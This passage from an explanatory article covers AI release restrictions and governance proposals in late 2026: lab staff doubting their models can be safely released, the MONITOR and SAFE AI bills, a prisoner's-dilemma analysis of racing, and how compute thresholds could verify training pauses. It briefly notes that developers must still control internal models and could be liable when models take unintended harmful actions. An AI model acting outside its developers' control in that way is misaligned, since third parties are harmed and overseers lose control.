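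On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face break-in supports Anthropic's point, because one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. An internal-only policy would keep such a model away from criminals, but its developer would still have to control it.

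The government has already delayed releases without settled rules for doing so. It restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Nolan reports that officials also made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers. On 29 September, companies made voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

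Bills in Congress would go further, but none had become law by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what Marcus wanted in 2023, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and if open models stay about half a year behind closed ones, they could match today's best closed models well before then. Neither proposal could stop a developer abroad from putting model weights online.

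### Why companies don't slow down alone

Axios describes the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives invented scores for one company. Higher scores are better for that company.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

In a simple model of two competing chatbot companies, each scores one point more by racing than by slowing deployment, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and score 1 point each, although they would each have scored 3 if both had slowed. An agreement to slow helps only if the expected penalty for breaking it is greater than the one point gained. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty has to be more than 2 points.

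But a company may believe that racing ahead alone could end in disaster for itself too, which would lower its payoff for doing so from 4 to 2. It would then prefer to slow down if its rival did the same, and in this example it would only need to think that its rival was more likely than not to slow down. Such companies would need little threat of punishment, but they would need reliable information about what the others were doing. "Pacing the Frontier" suggests that at least some senior staff think this way. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for instance, wrote that no developer is willing to stop alone and that survival depends on slowing down together.

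How hard an agreement is to verify depends on what kind of slowing it requires. Anyone can see whether a company has opened a chatbot to the public or published a model's weights. Auditors would need the customer list and usage records to confirm that only approved customers have access. A pause in training is much harder to verify, because training happens inside data centres, and the same chips can be used to train a model or to run one for users. Counting chips would therefore not be enough, and inspectors would need some record of how the chips had been used that did not reveal the company's trade secrets.

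In 2023 the Future of Life Institute suggested pausing training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing, and also tracking large pools of chips. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days, and a hidden cluster of 10,000 would take about 290 days. Inspectors who find every large site but miss the small ones would therefore slow a cheater roughly tenfold. The limit would also have to fall over time, because better methods keep reducing the computing that a given ability requires.

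Some experts whom Nolan cites propose an agreement modelled on nuclear arms control. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Models would be harder to track than missiles because someone can copy a model file in hours, so a treaty would also have to cover chips and secure the model weights. In the meantime, American companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out that a joint slowdown raises antitrust problems, since competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.
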